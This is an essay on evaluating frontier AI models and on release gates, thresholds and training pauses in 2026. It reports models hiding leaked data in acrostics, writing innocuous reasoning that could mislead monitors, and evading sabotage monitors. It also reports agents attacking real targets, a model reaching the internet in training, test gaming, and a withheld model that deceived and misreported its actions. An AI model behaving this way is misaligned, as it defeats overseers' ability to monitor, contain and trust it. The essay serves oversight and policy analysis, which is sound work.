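| What the monitor sees | Astra compared with GPT-5.6 Sol |
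|---|---|
| Chain of thought only | Lower at most lengths of reasoning |
| Actions and answers only | Higher |
| Everything | Generally lower |

Most of the decline in the first row came from shorter reasoning. Astra often wrote little or nothing before acting, so the monitor had less to read, and much of the gap closed when both models wrote at length. The second row improved partly because Astra was worse at hiding what it was doing. In one test, both models smuggled out confidential figures, but Astra put them in conspicuous blocks of code, while Sol used subtler methods such as acrostics.

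Astra is much better than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5 at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. OpenAI gave the models questions along with an instruction about their chain of thought, such as to avoid certain words. When the reasoning was 750 to 1,250 tokens long, Astra followed the instruction in 60.9% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and GPT-5.5 in 1.7%. When told not to think about a history question, Astra wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and then answered correctly. A model with this skill could in principle write innocent-looking reasoning to mislead a monitor.

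OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide the reasoning that a hard task requires inside unrelated text, so it could conceal only what it could do without written reasoning. But AISI's tests suggest that this range is growing, and that the length of task a model can complete without a chain of thought may have increased about tenfold. In sabotage tests where OpenAI told Astra to avoid detection, it almost never got past a sensitive monitor that could see everything. But the monitors OpenAI uses in practice, which must also limit false alarms, sometimes failed to give Astra's sabotage the top priority that pages the security team.

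OpenAI says it will not accept a decline in monitoring beyond a certain limit without new ways to show that its models are aligned, but the system card doesn't specify the limit. OpenAI is also investigating monitors that read a model's internal activity instead of its words. Developers can also use a stronger monitor. METR (2026) measured how detection of a hidden side task depends on the relative strength of the agent and its monitor. A regulator could use such results to require a minimum score before a developer relies on monitoring as a safeguard.

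### What a model says and what it does

It is easy to ask a model whether an action would be wrong, but its answer may not predict what it does. On 28 July 2026, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving its systems during a routine test of AI agents' hacking ability. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the agents had open internet access and that some of their safety filters were off. Some agents had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. One model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, had targeted a real software project. AISI reported no resulting harm.

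In October, AISI published an analysis based on replays of the scenario. When asked separately, the model often described the action as harmful, but telling it that the target was a real person unconnected to the test did not make it attack less often. Astra behaved similarly in AISI's simulated exercises. In runs chosen because they were likely to go wrong, it considered the limits of its assignment every time and still often broke them.

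The July test was also flawed. According to Cyber Daily, AISI had misconfigured the tasks so that they had no apparent solution, which pushed the models towards more extreme methods. AISI also hadn't realised that models with alignment training needed explicit instructions not to manipulate people. The test is a poor guide to how often a model would behave this way in ordinary work, but it is still good evidence that a model may take an action even when it can identify that action as harmful.

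A developer that wants to know how a model behaves under pressure has to test it that way, in an environment it can't escape. AISI's replays are a good method because they change one fact at a time and show whether the model's behavior changes. Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays but also mentioned being in a test more often, so even this method doesn't avoid evaluation awareness.

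### Tests that run out

A test stops being informative once models score close to full marks. METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, postpones this by using the length of tasks instead of a percentage score. METR pays skilled professionals to do software tasks and records how long they take, then fits a curve to each model's chance of success on tasks of different lengths. One way to write such a curve is

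P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

where t is the time a person needs, b sets how quickly success falls with length, and h is the time horizon. When t = h, the model has a 50% chance of success. The horizon measures a task's difficulty for people, so a 10-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model works for 10 hours.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) gives the doubling time of about 3.6 months and reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models in November. METR had to add harder tasks to measure horizons this long, because it had warned in May that its existing tasks gave unreliable results above 16 hours. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 ranged from 5 to 66 hours. At the current pace, progress from the low end of that range to the high end would take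 more than 13 months.

High reliability is even harder to measure. If b is 1 in the formula, a model with a 27-hour horizon succeeds 99% of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes or less. METR would need many very short tasks to check this, and a few broken tasks could ruin the result. Yet an institution relying on an AI system to guard something important cares far more about 99% reliability than about 50%.

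Work that requires judgement poses a different measurement problem because nobody can score it automatically. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. People had to make these assessments, which is slow, and they may disagree.

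AI agents succeed at real work much less often than their time horizons suggest. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses such figures to argue that METR's chart badly overstates what AI can do and how fast it is improving. The comparison is fair for judging whether AI can automate whole jobs, and METR itself says that its tasks are tidier than real work. It is less reassuring about misuse, because many steps in a cyberattack have a clear test of success. Naam's figures also show that the success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months.

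Anthropic had the same difficulty with its own tests. A blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the company still rated the risk from automated AI research as low, but less confidently, because models had reached the top of its best tests. A test that every new model passes cannot distinguish a model just above the threshold from one far beyond it.

### Evaluators inside the companies

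The people with the best access to a model usually work for the company that hopes to sell it. Even if they are honest, they have reasons to choose an easier test or a more favorable interpretation. They can also miss problems. The same commentary reports that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in one of its chemical and biological safeguards, which it had not noticed at the time.

Outside reviewers can catch weak arguments. METR reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's risk report of February 2026, drawing partly on unpublished evidence from an earlier review. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was low. A regulator would want to know this before relying on the report, even though it does not show that the risk was high.

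Since October 2026, evaluators have also begun working inside the companies for longer periods. Anthropic announced "employee-like" access for six METR staff and compared them to the examiners that regulators station in large banks. OpenAI had already tried a short pilot with METR and Redwood Research, and in November it signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. In the table, the pilot's terms come from CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, and most of Apollo's terms come from Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

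| Arrangement | Access | Right to publish | Company's power |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, announced October 2026 | Six staff, with access to premises and researchers | Anthropic can't veto reports | Can require narrow redactions |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July–August 2026 | One researcher each, accompanied on site and using OpenAI's devices | A broad summary of a 61-page report | Could redact, and the evaluators couldn't independently disclose that it had |
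| Apollo at OpenAI, from November 2026 | Six people for four months | Two reports, which include the questions Apollo couldn't assess | Can request redaction of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |

The other three work on narrower subjects. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR will study alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, Transluce will look for gaps in its alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

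Critics think these terms fall well short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, says that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages and that only two seem free to talk to employees. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which could easily deter someone worried about their manager. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way, though it may disclose that OpenAI refused. OpenAI replies that no standards yet exist for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to other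 staff, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

Evaluators' broader access at Anthropic has not guaranteed that the public sees the evidence. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks there and concluded that AI development at the company was going very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic wanted to avoid helping competitors speed up their own research. That concern is reasonable, but it also gives the company a convenient reason to withhold evidence. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published earlier in the year, covered four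 companies and had no important redactions beyond those it noted.

The right to disclose redactions is valuable because it lets readers give less weight to conclusions whose evidence they can't see. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. In an earlier review, METR (2026) judged redactions by their scope, the reasons for them, whether they balanced the company's interests against the public's, and whether they were material. Readers had no such information under the terms of OpenAI's summer pilot.

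Outside evaluators of AI companies have less independence and authority than bank examiners. In the United States, examiners work for public agencies, and a bank can't choose them, send them away or withhold its records. Mother Jones points out that METR's access depends on company policy, and critics doubt that an evaluator can check a company whose cooperation it needs. Bank examiners' reports are mostly confidential too, but an agency with the power to order changes receives them in full. METR saw the evidence that Anthropic redacted, but it can't order Anthropic to do anything. Sending the unredacted report to a regulator would give the evidence to someone who could act on it while protecting Anthropic's secrets from competitors.

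### Decisions under doubtful evidence

An institution that can't measure a risk precisely should act well before the limit. The margin has to cover both the error in the measurement and the progress that models make while the institution responds. If the error could be a factor of e, the response takes t months and the measured ability doubles every d months, then

trigger = limit / (e × 2^(t/d))

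Suppose a regulator wants extra safeguards in place before models can do 100-hour tasks, its estimates of the task length models can handle could be too low by a factor of two, and that length doubles every 3.6 months. If the regulator needs nine months to respond, it should start when its estimate reaches about 9 hours. If it needs one month, it can wait until about 41 hours. A slow regulator therefore has to interfere with many more models to get the same protection, which gives developers a good reason to want a fast one.

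Several indicators are more reliable than one only if they fail for different reasons. Suppose each of three tests misses 20% of dangerous models. If the failures are independent, only 0.8% of dangerous models will pass all three. But if one dangerous model in ten can recognise every test and behave well throughout, at least 10% will pass, and a fourth test of the same kind will not catch them. Institutions should therefore combine a test of ability with monitoring of real use, an examination of the model's internal activity and incident reports from outsiders. Two methods that both rely on a model's chain of thought reflecting its actual reasoning should count as little more than one.

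Even good indicators will sometimes leave the question open, so the institution also needs a rule for who bears the burden of proof. Let p be the chance that a model is dangerous, L the loss from wrongly treating it as safe, and C the cost of wrongly holding it back. Treating it as safe has the lower expected cost only if pL < (1 − p)C, which means

p < C / (C + L)

If wrongly approving a model would do as much harm as wrongly delaying it, the model should go ahead unless it is more likely than not to be dangerous. If wrongly approving it would do 1,000 times as much harm, the chance of danger has to be below about 1 in 1,000, and inconclusive evidence will rarely establish that. The developer should therefore bear the burden of proof for catastrophic harms. The developer also holds most of the evidence and decides how much of it outsiders see, so it is in the best position to resolve the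 doubt. For minor, repairable harms, the burden could reasonably fall on whoever wants the restriction.

The main objection is that no developer may be able to meet this burden. If capable models recognise most tests, every test of their inclinations could be inconclusive, and the rule would amount to a ban nobody voted for. But the developer doesn't have to prove that the model is harmless in every setting. It could show that a model with few permissions and no internet access can't do catastrophic damage whatever its inclinations, then ask to give the model wider access as better evidence arrives. Evidence that the developer withholds from the regulator should not count towards meeting the burden.

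## Should thresholds decide whether a model is released?

Someone eventually has to turn doubtful evidence into a decision to release a model or hold it back. A release gate sets out how to do this. The one in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework works roughly as follows:

1. Test. OpenAI runs automated tests to see whether the model may have reached a new risk tier.
2. Compare. A score below the threshold can help to rule out the new tier. A score above it doesn't prove that the model has reached the tier, so OpenAI also weighs other evidence.
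3. Add safeguards or hold the model back. If the residual risk is too high, OpenAI does not deploy the model unless extra safeguards reduce the risk enough.
4. Decide. If OpenAI accepts the risk, it records its reasons and the foreseeable changes that could invalidate them.
5. Review. After release, OpenAI considers every six months whether to update its report on its most capable models, or sooner if something such as a serious incident undermines its reasons.

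A developer can limit a model's release instead of blocking it, by giving the model to a few customers first or by reserving its most dangerous abilities for people it has vetted.

By December 2025, twelve companies had published safety policies for frontier models. Nine of them included conditions for halting a deployment, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

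### Who decides, and who can overrule them?

OpenAI's leadership decides whether to release a model after hearing from a Safety Advisory Group, and the board can reverse the decision. The directors of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary oversee the process for the EU. Outside evaluators can advise but have no veto.

A company can also change its own rules. OpenAI presents material changes to its governance framework to a committee of the board and publishes them, with its reasons, within 30 days. A company with this arrangement could raise a threshold shortly before releasing a model that would have crossed it, and the public might not find out for a month.

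American officials had little formal say over GPT-6 Astra. A White House official says in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) that OpenAI "voluntarily informed the administration" of the model's delay. The administration was still working out how to review models before release, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over 'critical' cyber risk*.

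### What does the law require?

A developer that only has to publish its thresholds could still release a model that has crossed one. A duty to obey the thresholds is stronger, but it may achieve little if the developer chooses them.

| Rule | Main duty on the developer | Government's power over release |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Define measurable risk tiers, and proceed only if it judges the risk acceptable | Under the AI Act, the European Commission can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model |
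| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and comply with it | No approval before release, but fines for violations |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report serious incidents | No approval before release, but fines for violations |
| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | Similar duties, with annual independent audits from 2028 | No approval before release |
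| Frontier Act (proposed) | Follow any emergency order | The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict development if there is an "imminent catastrophic risk" |
| Amodei's plan (proposed) | Submit models above a compute threshold to outside testing | Could block or reverse a release |

The EU Code is voluntary, but companies can sign it to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Its risk-acceptance step is the closest in this table to a release gate already in force. The developer still judges first what risk is acceptable, though the Commission can challenge that judgement.

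California's law requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework, so Amodei understates it by classing the three state laws as transparency laws. Under this duty, however, a developer that promises to stop at a precise threshold takes on a legal risk that a vaguer competitor avoids. Illinois's audits could help by letting an outsider regularly examine what developers do.

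California came closer to a mandatory gate in 2024, when its legislature passed SB 1047. The bill would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

Amodei's plan would go further than the state laws because the developer would no longer judge its own model. The tester could be a government agency, as in aviation, or a private organisation that the government authorises and inspects. Officials could block a model only over the risk of cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control or automated research that speeds up the other three. The Frontier Act's power is more of an emergency measure, since a developer could release a model without approval unless the danger was imminent.

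### Why OpenAI released one model and held back another

In August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, so it slowed the model's development and release, as its Preparedness Framework required. On 1 September it confirmed the rating and judged the new safeguards sufficient. It released Astra two days later, 27 days after Axios reported the slowdown.

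OpenAI limited access to the model's most advanced cyber abilities. A small group of testers got access first, and vetted defenders were to get it later through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Astra refuses a wider range of requests from accounts that look risky.

OpenAI gave two main reasons for the wider release. It believed its safeguards met the standard in its Preparedness Framework. It also found Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to respect safety and security restrictions. OpenAI wrote that this made it confident in releasing Astra even though monitors could learn much less from the model's reasoning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on launch day, lists that decline among the seven most important things to know about the launch.

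Outside testers had not established that Astra was safe. Apollo did not consider its results substantial evidence either way, and AISI could not complete its tests of how well monitors could oversee Astra when it worked as an agent.

OpenAI therefore added safeguards as though the model had a dangerous ability when it could not rule that ability out, but relied on its own tests and monitoring when outsiders could not establish that the model would behave well. A release rule that put the whole burden of proof on the developer would probably have held Astra back for longer. More time might not have settled whether Astra would behave well, because it would still have recognised many of the tests, but three days was very little for Apollo to examine the first model at the Critical level.

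The comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol is also weaker than it looks, because Astra can build attacks that Sol could not. If a new model misbehaves half as often but does more than twice as much damage each time, the risk goes up. The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic* credits OpenAI for disclosing the oversight problem at launch, but objects that the company was selling a model whose behaviour it had not fixed.

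On 28 September, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised task and telling users what it had done. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes gave an inaccurate account of its actions.

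Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its limits and stopping it from giving up too easily. GPT-6.1 Astra was less "lazy" than earlier models. The persistence that helps an agent finish a difficult task can also lead it to take unauthorised actions, so a developer may have to make a model less useful to meet its own release threshold.

A capability threshold did not automatically determine either decision. GPT-6 Astra crossed OpenAI's highest cyber threshold but still went on sale, because crossing it only required stronger safeguards. OpenAI's stated reasons for holding back GPT-6.1 Astra concerned the model's behaviour rather than a new dangerous ability. Jain called the company's bar for safety "extremely high" but gave no figure, so outsiders could not tell how far GPT-6.1 Astra fell short or whether GPT-6 Astra would have passed the same tests.

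### Why commit to a threshold in advance?

People judge risks differently when a product is ready to sell. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called Astra a "generational leap" and said he personally believed the company had reached artificial general intelligence. Someone that enthusiastic about a model is badly placed to decide on launch day how much risk is too much. A threshold lets the company make part of that decision before then.

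The GPT-6.1 decision is some evidence that a company can resist this pressure. OpenAI announced the decision shortly before its developer conference, where it has previously unveiled products. But GPT-6 Astra was already on sale, so holding back its successor probably cost less than withholding Astra would have.

A known threshold also gives developers time to prepare. No OpenAI model has reached the Critical level for biology, but the company has begun developing four scenarios of how a model at that level could cause harm. It also held a two-day workshop with 25 scientists and biosecurity leaders on the obstacles an attacker would likely face and the tests the company should use. If regulators decided case by case, developers would have less idea what to prepare for.

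The argument for a gate is strongest when a developer plans to publish a model's weights. When OpenAI delayed an open-weight model in July 2025, Samaa TV quoted Altman as saying that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back". Review after release, the last step of the gate, can therefore reveal a mistake but not undo it. It would make sense to require stronger evidence before publishing weights than before offering the same model only on the company's own servers.

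### Can a threshold be precise enough?

OpenAI's test of hands-on biological knowledge shows how misleading an exact threshold can be. The threshold was 80%. Astra scored 63% if refusals counted as wrong answers and 90% if they counted as right ones, so whether it exceeded the threshold depended on the scoring method. The test also has only 60 questions, so a model that would answer 80% of such questions correctly in the long run would usually score between 70% and 90%.

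Some thresholds rest on little evidence. OpenAI said setting a threshold was "difficult" for three new tests of Critical biological ability. It relied on internal discussion, a survey of 14 outside experts and, for one test, some experimental data. Experienced testers can also get different results. OpenAI's experts watched Astra break into a well-defended browser, but the security company Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets.

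Other verdicts depend on judgement even when numbers are available. METR (2026) concluded in June that GPT-5.6 Sol had not reached OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement. It did not consider its own measurements of the model robust, so it relied on other test scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI progress.

The best reply is that a threshold doesn't have to be exact if crossing it only leads to further tests or stronger safeguards. OpenAI uses the higher, refusal-adjusted score as a cautious estimate and treats Astra as High in biology. Overestimating the model's capability makes it somewhat less convenient to use, whereas underestimating it could help someone make a weapon. A precise threshold would be harder to defend if crossing it meant an automatic ban.

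### What does a gate delay?

A gate can hold back many harmless models even if its tests are good. Suppose 5 of every 100 new models are dangerous, and a test flags 90% of the dangerous ones and 20% of the safe ones. On average it will flag 4.5 dangerous models and 19 safe ones, so about four in five flagged models will be safe. If models were held back only when they also failed a second, independent test of the same quality, the number of safe models held back would fall to about 4, but the share of dangerous models that got through would rise from 10% to 19%.

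Restrictions also affect security staff, who often build a small working attack to check whether a software flaw is real. In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed 2.4% of such tasks with its standard safeguards and 92% with Daybreak Blue. Vetted access could therefore restore most of the benefit for defenders who qualify, though a small hospital's IT department may find it harder to apply than a large security company.

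Amodei wants stricter approval for AI models but faster approval for medicines. He complains that new drugs typically take seven or eight years to pass through regulators, partly because the process is based on the assumption that most drugs don't work or aren't safe. A critic could reasonably ask why an AI regulator wouldn't become just as slow.

Astra's 27-day delay suggests that a release gate can work much faster than drug approval, at least when the company runs it. A law could give the regulator a deadline, but it would also have to specify whether the model can be released if the regulator misses it, and that choice might matter more than the deadline.

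### Do thresholds go out of date?

Tests can go out of date within months. OpenAI has retired both tests it used to identify High cyber ability because models had become too good at them. It also retired a test in which models predicted which proteins would bind. Models were supposed to work out how many of five candidates were correct, but the name of a setting contained "single_true", and some earlier versions of Astra inferred from it that only one was.

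A developer can also run out of tiers. The EU Code requires at least one tier that the model has not reached. OpenAI's governance framework has only three cyber tiers, and the third is worded nearly identically to the Critical level that Astra met. To satisfy the Code for Astra, OpenAI would have to add a fourth tier.

Lawmakers can put the duty to test in law and leave the tests and scores to a body that can revise them quickly. OpenAI reassesses its governance framework at least once every 12 months. That may be too slow, because if the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every 3.6 months, it grows about tenfold in a year. More frequent revision would help, but each revision is a chance to weaken the rule, so the regulator should publish the old and new versions and explain the change.

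### Is the danger in the model or in its use?

In his veto message, Newsom objected that SB 1047 did not consider whether developers were deploying a system in a high-risk setting. The same model can help a criminal attack a bank and help the bank find its weak points, so a rule about the model may restrict both uses.

OpenAI takes a similar view of manipulation. It says in its governance framework that monitoring after release may address risks such as political influence campaigns better than testing the model beforehand. This seems right, because persuasive writing is useful in many ordinary jobs, and a campaign is easier to recognise from how people use multiple accounts than from one model's answers.

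The objection is weaker for harms that happen quickly or can't be reversed. OpenAI's monitor for unauthorised actions runs alongside Astra's work, so the model can do damage before the monitor intervenes. For some requests through OpenAI's API, the system can send an alert but can't automatically pause the conversation. And if a developer has published the weights, it can't monitor how others use them. A sensible release gate would include conditions on access and use as well as an assessment of the model, much as OpenAI did with Daybreak Blue.

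### Who gains from the rules?

David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former AI adviser in the Trump administration, thinks AI companies should manage safety risks themselves. CBS News reports that he accepts some caution is warranted but says the warnings are "becoming a panic". In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it is supposed to control.

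The suspicion is reasonable, since Anthropic would help to shape rules that its competitors had to follow. Testing can also be expensive. One part of OpenAI's automated search for ways around Astra's safeguards took an estimated 200,000 hours on a standard AI chip. At $2 an hour, that would come to $400,000, which is little for OpenAI but a lot for a start-up.

Lawmakers can exempt small companies. New York's RAISE Act applies its main duties to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and Amodei would use a compute threshold. These exemptions reduce the burden on newcomers but may miss a dangerous model from a small company.

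Developers of open-weight models have a stronger complaint. If models could be released only when their developers could monitor them afterward, Anthropic and OpenAI could easily comply, but no one who publishes weights could. The best reply is that the two kinds of release are treated differently because their risks really do differ. That reply would justify the requirement only for models above a high threshold of danger. Applying the requirement to every model would protect incumbents from cheaper competitors without improving safety much.

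Conservatives who distrust regulators may also fear that officials will favour their friends. A government that can block a release could delay a company that had criticised it, or clear a donor's model quickly. Amodei acknowledges this danger and wants legal protections against arbitrary decisions and political favouritism. Such protections could include the same published tests for every developer, written reasons for each refusal and a quick appeal to a court.

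This objection partly conflicts with the one about false precision. Fixed scores leave officials less room for favouritism but give too much weight to imperfect tests. Expert judgement can take account of a test's flaws, but it also gives officials more discretion. Amodei's idea of several authorised private evaluators might reduce both problems, provided developers can't choose the most lenient one.

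### Where do people disagree?

Much of the disagreement is about facts. Suppose a three-month review would halve a model's chance of causing a disaster, but would delay benefits that save 1,000 lives a month. If the chance without a review is 1 in 100 and the disaster would kill a million people, the review would save 5,000 lives on average, more than the 3,000 lost to the delay. If the chance is 1 in 1,000, the review would save only 500.

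Amodei and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, would probably choose very different numbers. CBS News reports that Huang calls warnings of human extinction "doomsday narratives", while President Trump calls the idea that AI could endanger humanity a "hoax". Regulators could narrow some of these disagreements by recording how many models the gates held back, how many of those later proved harmless, and whether small developers left the market after a new rule.

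Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same numbers. The calculation gives a death in a catastrophe the same weight as a death from a delayed medicine, but the Dutch nuclear limits are far stricter about large accidents. Some people object to letting a government decide which software a company may publish, even if the policy would save lives on balance. Others think no company should be free to take a 1 in 1,000 risk of killing a million strangers, however large the benefits.

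## Should thresholds also stop training and research?

A release gate does not prevent harm that a model causes before release. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal evaluation, so even a perfect release gate would not have stopped them. Thieves could also copy an unreleased model's weights and run it without the safeguards the developer planned to add.

An unreleased model can also help build its successor. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship, on average, eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. The amount of code is a poor measure of progress, but Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI has been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer of 2026, mainly because AI is getting better at building AI. If a developer withholds a dangerous model from customers but lets its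 own researchers use it, the public loses the model's benefits and the next dangerous model still arrives sooner.

The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes commitments by developers to delay "deployment and/or development" if a model has a certain capability and the required safeguards aren't ready. In 2026, two developers paused parts of their training.

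### The pauses of 2026

On 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI disclosed that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. Eleven days later, it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, citing Astra's abilities and the Hugging Face incident. It kept its largest planned training run on hold while it carried out smaller ones to check the models' behaviour and test its safeguards. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI had never before paused any development over safety.

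During the pause, Astra training and evaluations that met OpenAI's new security standards could go ahead, while many others waited for OpenAI to move them to more secure systems. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work first.

Anthropic initially said that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require such a pause, as Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported on 19 August. On 1 September, Anthropic disclosed that it had stopped reinforcement learning in higher-risk environments for several weeks after its models took unauthorised actions, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). The incidents came to light in late July, so this pause was probably under way, or had only just ended, when Anthropic made its earlier statement.

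OpenAI paused again in September, after a model in training reached an outside chatbot. In November, Anthropic announced that it had delayed pretraining its next model.

| Announced in 2026 | Company | What stopped | Trigger | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | The Hugging Face incident and signs that Astra was at the Critical level | Two weeks, and longer for the largest run |
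| 1 September | Anthropic | Reinforcement learning in higher-risk environments, and some cybersecurity tests | Unauthorised actions by its models | Several weeks, and longer for some environments |
| Late September | OpenAI | Training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | A model in training reached the internet | Until OpenAI had confirmed the repair and attacked the system again to test it |
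| November | Anthropic | The start of pretraining for its next model | A need for better security and alignment | At least six weeks, from November to January |

Only OpenAI's August pause was clearly linked to a threshold the company had set in advance, though an incident was also part of the reason. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, wants pauses to be "predictable" and "verifiable" instead of ad hoc (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*).

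Verification is especially hard when a company delays something it has never announced. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day when pretraining starts. Anthropic had, however, told investors in a share prospectus in October that it had delayed a new model by more than a month. A false statement there would carry legal risk, so the blogger believes that there was some delay. But Anthropic alone decides when its security is good enough to start pretraining, and the products it was already selling arrived as usual.

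### Safety cases for training

On 28 September, eight days after its model reached the chatbot, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, guidelines that call for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally the documentation would be a safety case, but OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star" and doubts that AI can yet match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

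Developers of other dangerous technologies have for decades used safety cases to argue that a system is safe to deploy, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan explain in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) extends the idea to development. A safety case for development is harder to make because the model doesn't fully exist yet and may gain new abilities during training.

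The guidelines cover several kinds of protection, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* and ITHome's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report:

- Alignment: people and AI agents check the training tasks for flaws, and the scoring penalises models that exploit their test environment. Developers track how often models recognise tests and set thresholds that block the run. The programs that score a model can't see its written reasoning, because training might otherwise teach the model to hide its intentions there.
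- Containment: developers use saved copies of the model to attack the systems that are supposed to contain it, and then close the gaps they find.
- Monitoring: live monitors look for misaligned actions, and the run pauses automatically if nobody confirms a top-priority alert in time. Developers keep records in storage that nobody can edit.
- Approval: several senior people review the safety case, including the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and each can veto the run. Safety also counts in the performance reviews of the executives responsible.
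- Clean-up: developers can trace everything a misaligned model was used for, such as producing data or scores for other models, and undo its effects.

The September incident is a good test of the approach because OpenAI already had a safety case for that run. According to the company's statement, quoted in NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*, its assumptions included that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any successful attempt. The first assumption was false. Monitoring did detect the attempt, but the run still continued for two and a half hours. The safety case also needed to assume that a person or system would act on the alert, which the guidelines now address with the automatic pause.

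Writing the assumptions down was still useful. When one failed, OpenAI could see that the problem might affect other runs and paused those as well.

Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the guidelines would be a great improvement if OpenAI followed them fully, but would not amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, he suggests extending vetoes to the board and technical staff, so that one level of management doesn't hold them all. He would also count attempted violations as incidents even if safeguards blocked them, which would give much earlier warning. If containment stopped 99 of every 100 escape attempts, a developer that counted only successful escapes would, on average, record its first incident at the hundredth attempt.

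The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, so they don't cover pretraining or a developer's everyday use of its own models. OpenAI partly filled this gap in November. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages, research, internal deployment and external release, with a safety review before a model can move to the next. Internal deployment therefore requires a review, though OpenAI conducts it itself. A law could require the developer to send its safety case to a regulator or an outside evaluator with veto power.

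### Four ways to limit development

The first target of Amodei's November plan is recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build better AI models. Models already do this in mundane ways, such as by writing code to filter data. The extreme case is "full" recursive self-improvement, in which each model builds its successor without human involvement. Amodei thinks AI may soon be capable of this, and he thinks no company should do it.

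He suggests a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a developer could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models. A government agency could make the wait much longer. Amodei would also have an agency set capability thresholds for the frontier as a whole, with power to block risky training. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. Tech Trenches reports that alignment, security and safety work are exempt.

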